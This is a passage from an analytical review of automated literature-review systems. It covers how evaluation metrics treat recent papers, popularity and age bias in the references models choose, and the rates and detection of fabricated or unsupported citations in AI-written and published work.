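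Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine describe a different pattern in *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Higher Education. They say AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of works from 2023 onward, with little in between, and they blame publishers' paywalls for the gap. Academica's summary of the piece, *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, also reports their conclusion that such a review can't show how a field developed and so gives new research a poor foundation.

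Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this claim, and their results support its explanation better than its dates. Access clearly matters, since signing in to a university library raised Codex's share of the pre-2000 articles from 28% to 72%. But blocked websites and scanned images, as well as paywalls, kept articles out of reach.

The dates fit less well. Poe and Dryer's gap runs from the mid-1990s to the early 2020s, so it includes most of the articles that Al Kalbani and colleagues count as recent. The tools found 78% of those. The four articles from before 1995 are too few to show whether the tools find foundational works more easily than later ones.

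Poe and Dryer describe the references in finished reviews, while this test counted what a search returned. A model could find papers from the middle decades and then not cite them. Paywalls may also have a larger or smaller effect in other fields. The "missing middle" plausibly describes some reviews, but the evidence does not yet show that it is a general pattern.

### How scores can punish newer papers

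A system that finds the newest papers may still lose marks for citing them, because many evaluations compare its references with those of a human-written review. *SurGE* (2025), for example, measures recall against the human review's reference list, and other evaluations measure precision against such a list.

For example, a two-year-old human review might cite 120 papers, and a system's new review of the same topic might cite 100, of which 60 are in the human review and 40 are sound papers published since.

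overlap precision = 60 / 100 = 0.60

overlap recall = 60 / 120 = 0.50

A second system cites the same 60 papers and nothing newer. Its recall is also 0.50, but its precision is 60 / 60 = 1.00, so it scores higher even though its review is two years out of date.

Citing the 40 newer papers does not lower recall if the system can cite any number of references. If it can cite only 100, each newer paper replaces an older one. A third system that cites 100 papers from the human review and none from the past two years has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 100 / 120, or 0.83, both higher than the first system's.

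*SurGE* acknowledges that the human list is incomplete and treats it as a stand-in for what experts consider the core literature. That is reasonable for older work, but the list can't include papers that came out after it was written. In TaxoBench, Zhang and colleagues read the low precision of deep research agents as a sign that "peripheral papers" dominate the agents' results. Some of those papers may be newer than the human review, and the precision score alone can't show how many.

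One fix is to exclude papers that appeared after the human review from the count. The first system's precision would then be 60 / 60, the same as the second's. Someone would still have to judge whether the 40 newer papers belong, because the human list gives no information about them.

*SurveyGen-I* (2025) instead rewards newer references directly, with a "Recency Ratio":

recency ratio = references from the last few years / all references

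With a three-year window, the first system would score at least 0.40. This measure has the opposite flaw, because a system can raise its score by citing any recent paper, relevant or not.

### Keeping a review up to date

Human reviews also go out of date, and are often already behind when published. Fok, Siu and Weld (2025), in *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, interviewed 11 researchers who had written reviews in computing. Most said they had done the work one to two years before official publication. An automated review based on a two-month-old database would have a clear advantage, at least in the papers it could draw on. Fok and colleagues also cite an analysis in which over 25% of reviews needed updating within two years and some were out of date on the day they appeared.

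A living review is one that its authors keep updating as new work comes out. *Living Literature Reviews* (Kuhn, 2021) describes a version that stores a review's main content as linked data, a format that lets programs connect individual facts. Other people can then add new findings after publication. Researchers in a small case study rated the living versions above traditional ones, but their ratings don't measure whether anyone would keep the reviews current.

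In practice, people often don't update their reviews. Fok and colleagues cite a study of living systematic reviews on COVID-19, most of which were never updated. The researchers they interviewed liked the idea of updating but had little reason to do it, because universities give credit for publishing reviews but not for maintaining them. Updating is also more work than it looks, since adding a few papers can mean recalculating totals, redrawing figures, rewriting text and changing conclusions.

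Fok and colleagues distinguish three kinds of update to a review. An empirical update adds new results and corrects the numbers that depend on them. A structural update changes how the review organises the field, for example by adding a section. One researcher said that five papers on a new topic would not justify a section of their own, but 20 or 30 would. An interpretive update reconsiders the review's conclusions, for example if later work may have solved a problem that the review described as open.

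The researchers would let AI handle routine parts of this, such as updating statistics, refining search terms and screening new papers. They doubted that it could manage the interpretive part. Some also worried that it would miss papers during screening.

A review system could avoid the problem of partial updates by rewriting the whole review every month. That would cost little compared with human labour, but each version could choose different papers and organise them differently, so readers would have trouble telling whether the field had changed or only the review.

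## Choosing references: the pull of older and highly cited papers

A search usually turns up far more papers than a review can cite. SurveyWeave kept 395 background papers on average in addition to its 1,187 papers on the topic, but Zhang and colleagues report that the finished reviews cited only 157. Reference selection therefore removed about nine in ten of the papers that had passed the search and screening.

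Researchers have looked for two tendencies in how models choose references. One is popularity bias, which means citing highly cited papers more than human authors do in the same place. The other is an age gap, the difference in years between the papers a model cites and those human authors cite. The two often occur together because older papers have had longer to collect citations, but a model can favour highly cited papers without favouring old ones.

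The preferences for older papers and for highly cited ones can both come from what the model learned in training or from a ranking rule that uses citation counts. Developers can change a ranking rule, but they have much less control over what a model learns in training.

### What a model remembers

A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists and on many websites, so its title and authors appear often in a model's training data, while those of an obscure paper may appear only a few times. To test the effect, Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand in Google Scholar.

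Of the model's references, 81 corresponded to real papers, though many had errors in the details. These references matched the real ones more closely when the paper had more citations, with a correlation of 0.75 between the match and the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the match was almost word for word, though that threshold is rough because it comes from one model and a small sample. The median citation count was 818, even though the prompt asked for recent papers.

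According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model that recommends papers from memory is retrieving memorised text. On this view, the quality of its recommendations depends on how strongly it memorised each paper, and no step ranks the papers by merit.

If a model recalls famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, its reference list can tilt toward famous papers even if it has no preference for them. Suppose it proposes 50 of each and gets 90% of the famous references right but only 40% of the obscure ones. Removing every faulty reference leaves 45 famous papers and 20 obscure ones, so the famous share rises from 50% to 69%. Researchers who count only real references can mistake this effect for a preference.

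### Filling in missing citations

The most detailed comparison of human and model choices is *Citing Less Critically* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026). They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They masked 63,944 passages containing citations, one at a time, and asked six models to fill each gap.

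Each model received the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. It had to propose, from memory, as many real papers as the authors had cited there and write a replacement sentence. All 1,746 papers containing the gaps appeared after the models' training cut-offs, so no model could have memorised the missing sentences.

In one gap, the authors had cited a 2024 paper to support the claim that language models lack a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. GPT-5.1 proposed a 2023 paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and wrote a sentence to go with it. The suggestion is on the right topic but makes nearly the opposite point.

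A separate model then sorted all the sentences, human and generated, into three types. A supporting citation backs the paper's claims or approach, a contrasting one points to a competing method or a conflicting result, and a mentioning one gives background. Human authors chose different papers for each type:

| Type of citation | Typical citations of the human choice | Typical age of the human choice |
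|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 322 | 2.25 years |
| Supporting | 583 | 2.93 years |
| Mentioning | 670 | 3.07 years |

Except in contrasting citations, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose for the same type of citation. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gap, at 4.45 times, followed by GPT-5.1 at 3.59. Every model favoured highly cited papers most in supporting citations. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose papers with fewer citations than humans did (0.88 times as many for Qwen 2.5 and 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Haiku).

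The age gap was largest for contrasting citations, where the models cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans chose. The human choices had a typical age of 2.25 years, and GPT-5.1's were 2.86 years older. That puts GPT-5.1's at about five years, which is old for a field whose authors mostly cite work from the past two or three.

These comparisons match citations by type within each paper, not gap by gap. The models wrote fewer contrasting sentences than the human authors, so the two sets of contrasting citations come partly from different places in the text. Some of the difference in age or fame may therefore reflect where the models wrote contrasting sentences.

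Missing references could also distort the results. Liu and colleagues found 86.7% of the human references in Dimensions, a bibliographic database, but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models' references, and they excluded the rest. This would exaggerate the popularity bias if the models garbled obscure references more often than famous ones. Missing references are probably not the main cause of the bias, though, because the model with the highest share of matched references, DeepSeek V3.2, also had the largest gap from the human choices. The pattern also held in the 12,556 passages for which every model had at least one matched reference. In those passages, DeepSeek's supporting citations went to papers 4.74 times as highly cited as the human choices.

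Training cut-offs must explain some of the age gap, since a 2025 paper could cite work from a few months earlier that the models had never seen. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cited papers from before 2024. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for others, depending on the model, so cut-offs don't explain the whole pattern. Those figures are only the difference between the two gaps, so we can't tell from them how much of the original 1.6 to 3.3 years remained.

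Better models may not cite more like people. *Galactica* (2022), a paper on an early language model for science, reported that the model's citations came closer to the human distribution as its size increased. But the much newer GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the two largest popularity gaps of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Tests that seem to disagree

Other experiments appear to contradict these results, especially on age. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers, with the citations anonymized, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64% of the suggestions were real papers. These were older than the references chosen by humans, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher.

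The popularity bias in this test also appeared among papers published in the same period, so it does not come from age. When Algaba and colleagues compared each real suggestion with the human reference in the same place, the median citation counts still differed by 1,257, so the bias is not only due to which gaps the model could fill. They also told GPT-4 which of its suggestions did not exist and asked for replacements. This raised the share of real papers to about 86%, and the new suggestions had nearly the same characteristics as the old ones.

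Algaba and several of the same colleagues later ran a much larger test, reported in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for a full reference list for each. About 43% of the suggestions matched real papers. These had higher median citation counts than the human references in every field, and more than 60% of them were among the top 1% most cited papers of their field and year, more than twice the share among the human references.

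As a strong check on the filtering effect in this larger test, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's real references for each paper with an equal number of the most highly cited references in the human list (nine against nine, for example). The model's references still had more citations, so uneven recall alone does not account for the bias.

GPT-4o's preference for more recent references, reported in the abstract of the larger study, comes from references to papers that do not exist. GPT-4o tended to give these recent dates, much like the models in *GhostCite*. The preference seems to conflict with the age gap that Liu and colleagues found, but the real papers GPT-4o suggested had the same median publication year as the human references. They included too few papers from before 2000 and from the most recent years, and too many from 2000 to 2012. Removing the invented references would also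 remove the apparent preference for newer work.

The dates of the citing papers help explain why one test found an age gap and the other did not. The 166 machine learning papers appeared after GPT-4's training cut-off, so they could cite work it had never seen. The 10,000 papers date from 1999 to 2021, before GPT-4o's training cut-off, so the work they cite was not too new for it. Cut-offs may not be the only reason, because Algaba and colleagues report similar results on the 166 papers for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose training data included those papers.

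Tian, Liu and Bu (2024), in *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, concluded instead that models have no extra preference for highly cited papers. They asked three models for 50 real papers in each of four fields, including machine learning and deep learning, and the suggested papers had fewer citations on average than those in the comparison list. They also found that the models preferred recent work.

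The comparison list explains both findings. Tian and colleagues chose 50 classics per field by sorting papers by citation count and then screening them by hand. Because the list was chosen partly for high citation counts, almost any other selection would have fewer citations. Classics also tend to be old, so ordinary papers look recent beside them. Tian and colleagues also counted any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false, so their method is poorly suited to studying how models treat little-known papers.

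The conclusions in a later version of the work, *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seem to contradict each other. The abstract says that models tend to recommend papers with higher citation counts, but the results table lists that hypothesis as rejected. Both can be true if the baselines differ, since the models chose papers less famous than the classics but possibly more famous than the average paper.

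| Test | Task | Baseline | Citation counts | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fill gaps in 2025 papers | Human citations of the same type in the same paper | 1.3 to 4.5 times as high, except for contrasting citations | Older, most of all for contrasting citations |
| Algaba and colleagues, 166 papers | Fill gaps in introductions | Human references in the same introductions | Median 1,326 higher | Older |
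| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | Suggest a reference list from an abstract | The paper's own reference list | Higher in every field | Same median year, counting only real papers |
| Tian and colleagues | Name 50 papers in a field | 50 classics in that field | Lower | Newer |

In the three tests that compare models with ordinary human citing, the models favour highly cited papers. This is good evidence of popularity bias in models that cite from memory. The evidence for an age gap between model and human references is weaker, because the size of the gap depends on how new the human references are and on what type of citation the model is writing.

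Of these tasks, the closest to writing a review is in a 2023 experiment by Petiska, which Tian and colleagues summarise. Petiska asked ChatGPT for literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science and found that it favoured older, highly cited papers from well-known journals.

### Choosing from papers that a search supplies

Most review systems search for papers before they write, so the model chooses references from the search results. Searching could weaken the influence of the model's memory, because an obscure paper's title and abstract take up as much of the model's input as a famous one's. But the model may still prefer papers it recognises.

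Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search on a balanced sample of 599 gaps. Of the human citations, 33% were contrasting, compared with 10.9% of GPT-5.1's citations without search and 10.2% with it. They conclude that better retrieval alone won't solve the problems they found. However, this test measured only the tone of the citations, not how old or how highly cited the chosen papers were, so search may still reduce the popularity bias and the age gap.

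Chatbots that search the general web seem to favour popular sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that they cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned to real users, depending on the platform. The sites they cited ranked higher on a list of popular websites than the search results as a whole, and the difference was greatest for pages the model supplied from memory rather than from the search. This is only indirect evidence about papers, because a famous paper and an unread one on arXiv have the same website rank.

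A model may also respond to signs of a paper's prestige. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) describes a test that keeps the papers in the prompt the same and changes only signals such as citation counts, venues, institutions and the authors' h-indices, which measure how often other papers cite their work. If the model then recommends a different paper, the signals must be the reason. Developers could run this test on their own systems and, if the choices change, hide those details from the model when it selects references.

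### Ranking by citation count

Some systems also build popularity into their rules. SurveyWeave uses citations at several points, with different corrections for their weaknesses.

The first is the collection of background papers, which explain what the topic builds on. It is limited to 16 × √n papers, where n is the number of core papers, meaning those directly on the topic. For 400 core papers, the limit is 16 × 20 = 320. If the number of core papers quadruples to 1,600, the limit only doubles to 640, and the maximum share of background papers in the two groups combined falls from 44% to 29%. The reasoning is that a fairly small body of influential work gives enough context, however large the topic is.

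For topics with fewer than 256 core papers, the formula allows more background papers than core papers. Zhang and colleagues chose the number 16 by judgement. The system did not always reach the limit. Every topic had at least 324 core papers and so could have had at least 288 background papers, but at least one ended up with only 196.

SurveyWeave chooses background papers by how many citations they have from core papers, and uses overall citation counts only to break ties. Suppose a general paper on language models has 50,000 citations, 40 of them from core papers on detecting machine-written text. A paper on watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written, has 900 citations, 150 of them from core papers. SurveyWeave would rank the watermark paper first, despite its lower overall count.

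Counting citations within the core set corrects for fame outside the topic but not for age. The remaining bias towards older papers does limited harm in the background collection, since the main search should find new papers on the topic. SurveyWeave also gives part of the background list to papers that only one core paper cites, if room remains after the more widely cited ones. Among these, it favours references from core papers that the list doesn't yet represent.

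SurveyWeave also uses citations when it assigns papers to sections. For each section, an agent normally selects 3 to 10 papers from the 30 highest-ranked candidates. The ranking uses citation counts for older papers. For recent papers, whose counts don't yet mean much, it uses a quality score that a language model assigns when it summarizes the paper.

The quality score lets a new paper compete before anyone has cited it, but the result then depends on a model's judgement of quality. *Authority Bias* cites earlier work in which models acting as peer reviewers favoured prestige over merit, so a quality score could bring popularity bias back in another form. Citation counts and quality scores are also on different scales, and how a system combines them affects how many new papers reach the top 30. Zhang and colleagues tested SurveyWeave with some of the reviews between its agents removed, but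 those tests don't show what the quality score contributes.

After filling the sections, the agent takes the 30 core papers that other core papers cite most and places each in the section where a reader would expect it. This guards against omitting a paper that everyone in the field knows, but new papers get no equivalent guarantee.

SurveyForge corrects for age by grouping papers into two-year periods and ranking them by citations within each group. Its searches return up to 100 papers per query, and the ranking reduces these to 60 per subsection. *SurveyForge* (2025) credits this method with a more balanced set of references, after tests with three reviews on each of ten topics.

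Within a two-year period, a paper that came out 23 months ago is still compared with one from last month, and the older paper will nearly always have more citations. The periods also need updating. The last one in SurveyForge's published code ended on September 26, 2024, and Zhang and colleagues had to extend it before they could test the system on papers up to September 2026.

Another option is to set quotas. TargetedRAG, a simple system that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison, gives the model 300 papers. It takes the 100 papers that the topic's core papers cite most, then adds the 200 remaining papers most similar to the topic description. Citations therefore decide only the first 100 places. Similarity doesn't measure quality, though, so this method may replace famous papers with weak ones.

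### When a classic is the right choice

A review can have good reasons to cite highly cited papers. It should credit the people who introduced a method, and newcomers need to know which papers the rest of the field builds on. The figures from Liu and colleagues show that human authors also choose well-known papers for background. Zhang and colleagues give the example that a review of retrieval-augmented generation may need to cite a standard paper on language models that isn't about retrieval.

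An older, famous paper is a poor reference for a claim about the present. For example, the claim that current detectors fail on reworded text needs a recent test of current detectors. A famous paper from 2019 can't show what detectors do now, even if it is real and on topic. Human authors seem to follow this principle, because they cite newer and less famous papers when they criticise or compare than they do elsewhere. The models' age gap is largest in these critical and comparative sentences. In a review, these are often the sentences that readers use to choose between methods, and comparing a new method with an outdated one makes the new method look better than it is.

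Famous papers can also be too general for the claim. The models' popularity bias was strongest in supporting citations, where the precise experiment needed may be in a little-known paper. In the test on 10,000 papers, Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's suggestions were about as similar in content to the citing paper as the human references were. Most suggestions were therefore on topic, even though only 8.78% of the suggested papers that exist were in the citing paper's own reference list. But the researchers compared titles and abstracts, which doesn't show whether a reference supports a particular sentence.

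Human reference lists are an imperfect standard too. Liu and colleagues found that human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited the paper's authors or their collaborators in 0.5% to 1.6%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that such personal connections explain part of the disagreement between human reference lists and a model judge's ratings of relevance. Some of the obscure papers that human authors cite and models miss may therefore be there because the authors know each other, although collaborators may also be the experts on a narrow question. These citations are too few to explain the whole popularity bias, because removing a tenth of the human references, however obscure, would not make the typical citation count several times higher.

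The models' distance from these networks could help outsiders, but only if the models suggested a wide range of papers in place of those by the authors' friends. In the larger test by Algaba and colleagues, 28.7% of GPT-4o's suggestions of real papers also appeared in its lists for other papers. Highly cited papers tend to attract still more citations, which researchers call the Matthew effect. If many authors rely on the same few models, those models could strengthen this effect, and ranking rules that use citation counts would then push the same papers higher in the next review. Algaba and colleagues raise this as a risk and call for studies of real use over time to measure it.

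Choosing references for a single sentence is often easier than this suggests, because a review can cite both the classic paper and the most recent one to test that paper's claim.

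## Whether citations exist and support what is said

Automated reviews can contain four kinds of citation error. Suppose a system is reviewing software that detects machine-written text. It writes that light rewording halves a detector's accuracy, and cites "Lee, 2025". If no such paper exists, the reference is fabricated. If Lee's paper exists but came out in 2023, the reference is real but has wrong details. If the details are right but Lee tested translation rather than rewording, the citation does not support the sentence. The system may also make the claim without a citation, which leaves the reader no source to check.

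Fabricated references get the most attention, but they are the easiest citation errors to catch because a search for the title usually reveals them. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the paper.

### From memory, from retrieved papers, or after writing

A model that cites from memory often gets a famous paper's details right, but for an obscure paper it may combine a title, authors and journal from several different works. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls the result a chimeric reference and identifies nine in recent reviews of language model research. One gives the correct arXiv number for a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists invented authors. İlter counts this reference as fabricated, though it could also be classed as a real one with wrong details. The references don't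 prove that a model wrote them, but the same invented co-authors appear in more than one entry, which is hard to explain as human error.

A system that writes from retrieved papers can reject any reference outside its collection. SurveyWeave does this when it compiles the finished document, which makes fabricated references unlikely. The model can still cite a retrieved paper for a claim it doesn't support, or include uncited material from its training.

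Other systems write a sentence from the model's memory and then search for a reference. The search may return a paper on the same subject that doesn't report the stated result. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the agentic system *DeepSurvey*, blame this practice for many unsupported claims in earlier reviews.

AutoSurvey falls in between, because it supplies papers before writing but matches the bracketed titles to its database afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues ran it for comparison with SurveyWeave, they had to undo some matches because the program had treated mathematical notation in brackets as titles and linked it to papers.

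### Early rates, and why they are hard to compare

The best-known early figures come from models without search. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli et al. (2024) gave three models the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews on a shoulder injury and asked for matching studies. GPT-3.5 fabricated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 fabricated 28.6%, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, fabricated 91.4%. Of GPT-4's 119 references, 85 counted as real, but only 16 were in the original reviews.

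In a larger test, Tang, Duan and Cai (2025, *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*) asked five models for ten references on the topic of each of 1,105 reviews from 51 journals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share of real references, but even it fabricated some. Llama 3.2, a very small model, had the lowest share.

The two tests define a fabricated reference differently. Chelli and co-authors called a reference fabricated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Tang and colleagues counted a reference as real if the title and one other detail matched a real paper, or if at least three details other than the title matched. A reference with the right title and journal but the wrong first author and year is therefore fabricated in the first test and real in the second.

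In Tang and colleagues' test, all five models gave more accurate references when they wrote a short review than when they only listed references. Tang and colleagues suggest that the text and the references constrain each other. But the models received the abstract of the human-written review only when writing the short review, so this extra information may explain the improvement.

These rates are mostly out of date for systems that write from retrieved papers. Yang and colleagues report that 99.6% of DeepSurvey's citations matched entries in paper databases. Models still invent references when they write them from memory, as *GhostCite* found with models from 2025.

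### Fabricated references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mostly in social science and law) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

They first looked up every title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works and repaired titles that software had extracted badly, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

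An unmatched title doesn't prove fabrication, because databases lack some real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not classify individual references. They treated the unmatched share from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the increase. In simplified form:

fabricated references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT) × number of references

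By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, or about 12,700 fabricated references that month. The data end in August, so the estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes the trend continued through December. The total also depends heavily on the PubMed Central count, which was apparently scaled up from the 10% sample and made up nearly two thirds of the August figure.

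Subtracting the earlier rate removes errors that stay constant, but not those that grow. If authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, the method would count some of them as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is more likely too low, because their matching tolerates misspellings and checks only titles, so it doesn't catch a real title attached to the wrong claim.

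The audit also differs from the tests of models in that it covers references in papers that authors posted or published, and most of those papers aren't reviews. Typically a paper had a few fabricated references among many real ones, which would fit authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references, but this doesn't show where any particular reference came from.

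In the arXiv papers, author names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real person's publication record than those in real references. The names that did match tended to belong to scholars who were already prominent. These scholars had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

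The real references in the same papers also skewed towards prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that models steer authors towards famous names even when the cited paper exists, which would be consistent with the popularity bias found in direct tests. But authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published less before 2023, and newcomers may cite well-known names with or without a model.

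### How an audit can go wrong

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a separate audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Review articles had the highest rate.

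These figures are much lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, who estimate that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection. The Lancet's check may explain part of the difference. It covered only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) or a PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), so it would have missed fabricated references with neither.

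Errors in checking can also inflate counts of fabricated citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 reviews of language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question, he rechecked the same reviews, found that none of the 939 citations he had flagged was fabricated, and withdrew the figure. His software had extracted the references from PDF files, where it joined identifiers to the next word when spaces were lost and counted fragments of tables as citations.

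For the new check, İlter read the references from the reviews' source files and examined the doubtful ones by hand. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Eleven were in two reviews. That clustering makes the rate less certain than its published range of 0.08% to 0.25% suggests, because one more bad review in the sample could have raised it by half. For the same reason, the average is a poor guide to any one review, since 46 of the 50 had no fabricated references and one had seven.

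Zhao and colleagues also had to extract references from PDFs for the 39% of arXiv papers without source files. Their comparison with earlier years protects their results from extraction errors better than İlter's first method did, as long as those errors didn't become more common.

There is little doubt that fabricated references are increasing, because audits with different methods agree on it. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in 20 papers from natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%.

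### What "citation recall" measures

Many developers measure citation support with two scores from Wang and colleagues' AutoSurvey. Every sentence with at least one citation counts as a claim, and a language model decides whether the cited papers support it.

citation recall = cited sentences that their references fully support / all cited sentences

citation precision = citations that contribute to that support / all citations

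A citation contributes if the sentence's references together support it and one of two further conditions holds: the paper supports the sentence alone, or the other papers don't support it without this one. An invented subsection with four cited sentences shows how this works:

| Sentence | Papers cited | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | A |
| 2 | B, C | Yes, but B is enough and C is irrelevant | B |
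| 3 | D, E | Yes, but only together | D, E |
| 4 | F | No | None |

citation recall = 3 / 4 = 75%

citation precision = 4 / 6 = 67%

Unlike recall in a literature search, citation recall does not measure how many of the right papers the system found. If the field had 100 important papers and the subsection cited only six of them, its citation recall would still be 75%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, make the same distinction and warn that citation scores with similar names may be calculated differently.

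The scores also leave out sentences without citations. If the system deletes the citation to F and keeps the sentence, recall rises to 3 / 3, or 100%, and precision to 4 / 5, or 80%. The text is no more accurate, and the reader can no longer check sentence 4. In AutoSurvey's own citation check, Wang and colleagues let the model delete a faulty citation but not the sentence.

In 2024, AutoSurvey's longest reviews had a citation recall of 82% and a precision of 77%, compared with 86% and 78% for human-written reviews. The human-written reviews presumably fall short of 100% because people sometimes cite loosely, the model judge makes mistakes, or both.

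Wang and colleagues also switched off retrieval, so the model cited from memory while the program still matched every title to a real paper. Citation recall fell to about 60%, meaning that about four in ten cited sentences lacked support even though every reference existed.

They then examined 100 unsupported claims from AutoSurvey's reviews by hand. In 51, the review generalised beyond what the cited paper showed. For example, one sentence said that a method could benefit from multi-task learning, although the cited paper never addressed that method. In 39, the citation didn't fit the claim. In one case, the review cited a paper as a source for Europe's data protection law, but the paper only mentioned the law. Only 10 claims misstated what the paper said. The overgeneralised claims are probably the hardest for a reader to notice, because the cited paper is on the right subject and says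 something similar.

### Support in recent systems

Zhang and colleagues scored SurveyWeave and seven other systems with a method that also covers missing citations. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, extracts the factual claims from the finished review, including those without citations, and checks a sample of 120. It compares each claim with the 12 best-matching passages from the full text of the cited papers and can retrieve 12 more. If it finds a problem, a second check uses the complete text. The researchers count partly supported claims as unsupported and exclude claims whose sources they couldn't obtain.

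| System | Claims that the cited papers support | Needed citations present and correct | Attached citations that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 98.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| SurveyWeave | 97.6 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| TargetedRAG | 95.8 | 89.7 | 99.0 |
| AutoSurvey | 93.6 | 84.0 | 98.5 |
| SurveyForge | 93.1 | 82.2 | 98.4 |
| Codex | 85.8 | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| Deep Academic Survey | 63.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 |
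| InteractiveSurvey | 31.4 | 17.0 | 62.1 |

The bottom two rows are for reviews written with older models and released by other researchers. The other six systems all ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so differences between them come from how each system works.

Codex scored lowest on supplying citations where they were needed. About 36 of every 100 statements that needed a citation had none or cited the wrong work. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Codex collecting fewer papers than a full review would. The instructions may also matter, because AutoSurvey's writing prompt lists when to cite, such as for specific data or an established method, whereas Codex is only told to ground concrete claims in sources it has retrieved. The citations Codex did attach were nearly always relevant, so AutoSurvey's two scores would not have revealed its main fault.

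SurveyAgent-HKA, an agentic system that works from abstracts, scored highest for supported claims. TargetedRAG, AutoSurvey and SurveyForge were also given only titles and abstracts in this test, and the full papers supported more than 93% of their claims. A system that repeats abstracts will usually be right about what the papers claim, so a high support score doesn't mean it read the papers closely.

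Citation scores depend heavily on the test. AutoSurvey had 82% citation recall and 77% precision in its developers' test, but 44% and 34% in the test by Yang and colleagues, who used the same measures. The two tests used different writing models, judges and topics, and Yang and colleagues included topics outside computer science. A score from one test is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do in another, although comparisons within one test remain useful.

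### Automatic checks

Some checkers test only whether a reference exists and has the right details. Badalova and Mayr tried five such tools on three documents whose 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three had problems, ranging from untraceable works to wrong authors or identifiers.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
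| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the sound references. At that rate, it would raise about 80 false alarms on a list of 157 references that were all sound, and 157 is the average for a SurveyWeave review. Badalova and Mayr blame the false alarms on faulty extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases, among other things, and recommend manually checking anything a tool flags. The sample was only three documents, and one of them contained 26 of the 33 problems.

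Checking whether a cited paper supports a sentence is harder than checking whether the paper exists, because the checker has to compare the sentence with the paper. AutoSurvey includes a stage in which the model reconsiders its citations. When Wang and colleagues removed this stage, citation precision fell only from 77.2% to 76.4%, well within the variation between reviews.

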